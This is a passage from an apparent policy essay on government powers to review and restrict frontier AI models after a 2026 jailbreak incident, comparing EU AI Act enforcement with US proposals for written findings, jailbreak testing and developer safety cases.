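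The order also gave agencies until 1 August to design the review and decide which models it covers. A classified process sets the threshold. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train their models on them, but a company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell in advance whether its model will exceed it.

The European Union has more explicit powers. The European Commission could begin enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's commentary *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The Next Web reported that month, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

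Powers to inspect a model are process powers in Casper and colleagues' sense. The Commission has started with requests for information, and in early December it was still assessing the replies about the summer's incidents. That pace may be reasonable for deciding on a fine, but it would be far too slow for responding to a jailbreak that criminals were already using.

### Proposals for a written finding

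Several writers want rules that would let a government act quickly but require it to give reasons. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed proposal in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). It calls on the Commerce Department to publish its criteria for restricting a model, and on Congress to put them into law. CAISI would review the model, and the department's export control bureau could restrict it only on the basis of CAISI's written finding. The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers would receive the finding within 48 hours. The company could appeal, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

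Most of this would have helped in June. Someone would have had to write down what the jailbreak could do, and legislators would have seen the evidence within two days. But the 30-day limit would not have ended the order sooner, because the government withdrew it after 18 days.

The proposed standard of proof is too strict for some cases. Officials would have to show "broad, ongoing harm", and a jailbreak that nobody has used yet has caused none. If testers confirmed that a simple prompt let anyone attack hospitals with a Mythos-class model, the government would have to wait for the first attacks before it could order the model offline. A better standard would require officials to show that serious harm is likely enough to justify the order, and to estimate both the likelihood of that harm and how much of it the order would prevent. Those estimates would often be rough, but a company could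 challenge a specific number, and legislators could later check whether officials had been overconfident.

CNAS proposes a permanent process for the testing. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack, try variations on it, and run it against other companies' models. The proposal sets no deadline for this testing. Officials who feared an attack within hours might still want a temporary pause, and the rules would need to allow one.

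A different approach puts the burden of proof on developers. In *After Mythos*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for independent reviewers to examine the strongest models before release and for developers to write a safety case. A safety case, common in aviation and energy, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It sets out the evidence, the assumptions behind it and the remaining doubts.

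When evidence is thin, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. A model of unknown danger would stay on sale under the Atlantic Council's proposal, but would stay off the market if developers had to prove safety first. Requiring a safety case is reasonable for the few models that might exceed everything attackers already have. Holding back a model that only matches its rivals would prevent little harm, and the downsides could be large. A safety case also does nothing about copies of a model's skills that spread without the developer's consent, as the group acknowledges.

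Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, the threshold for a review would not depend on what companies volunteer, because that could discourage them from reporting dangers. The government would still need outsiders to come forward, as Amazon did with its warning in June.

Anthropic has also called for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. The company would benefit from such rules, since it lost sales in June while other companies' comparable tools stayed available. Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought in July that Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI law in 2026, and recommended starting with voluntary reviews at CAISI. The Commerce Department doesn't need a new law to publish its criteria or explain its orders, although a later administration could drop the practice just as easily.
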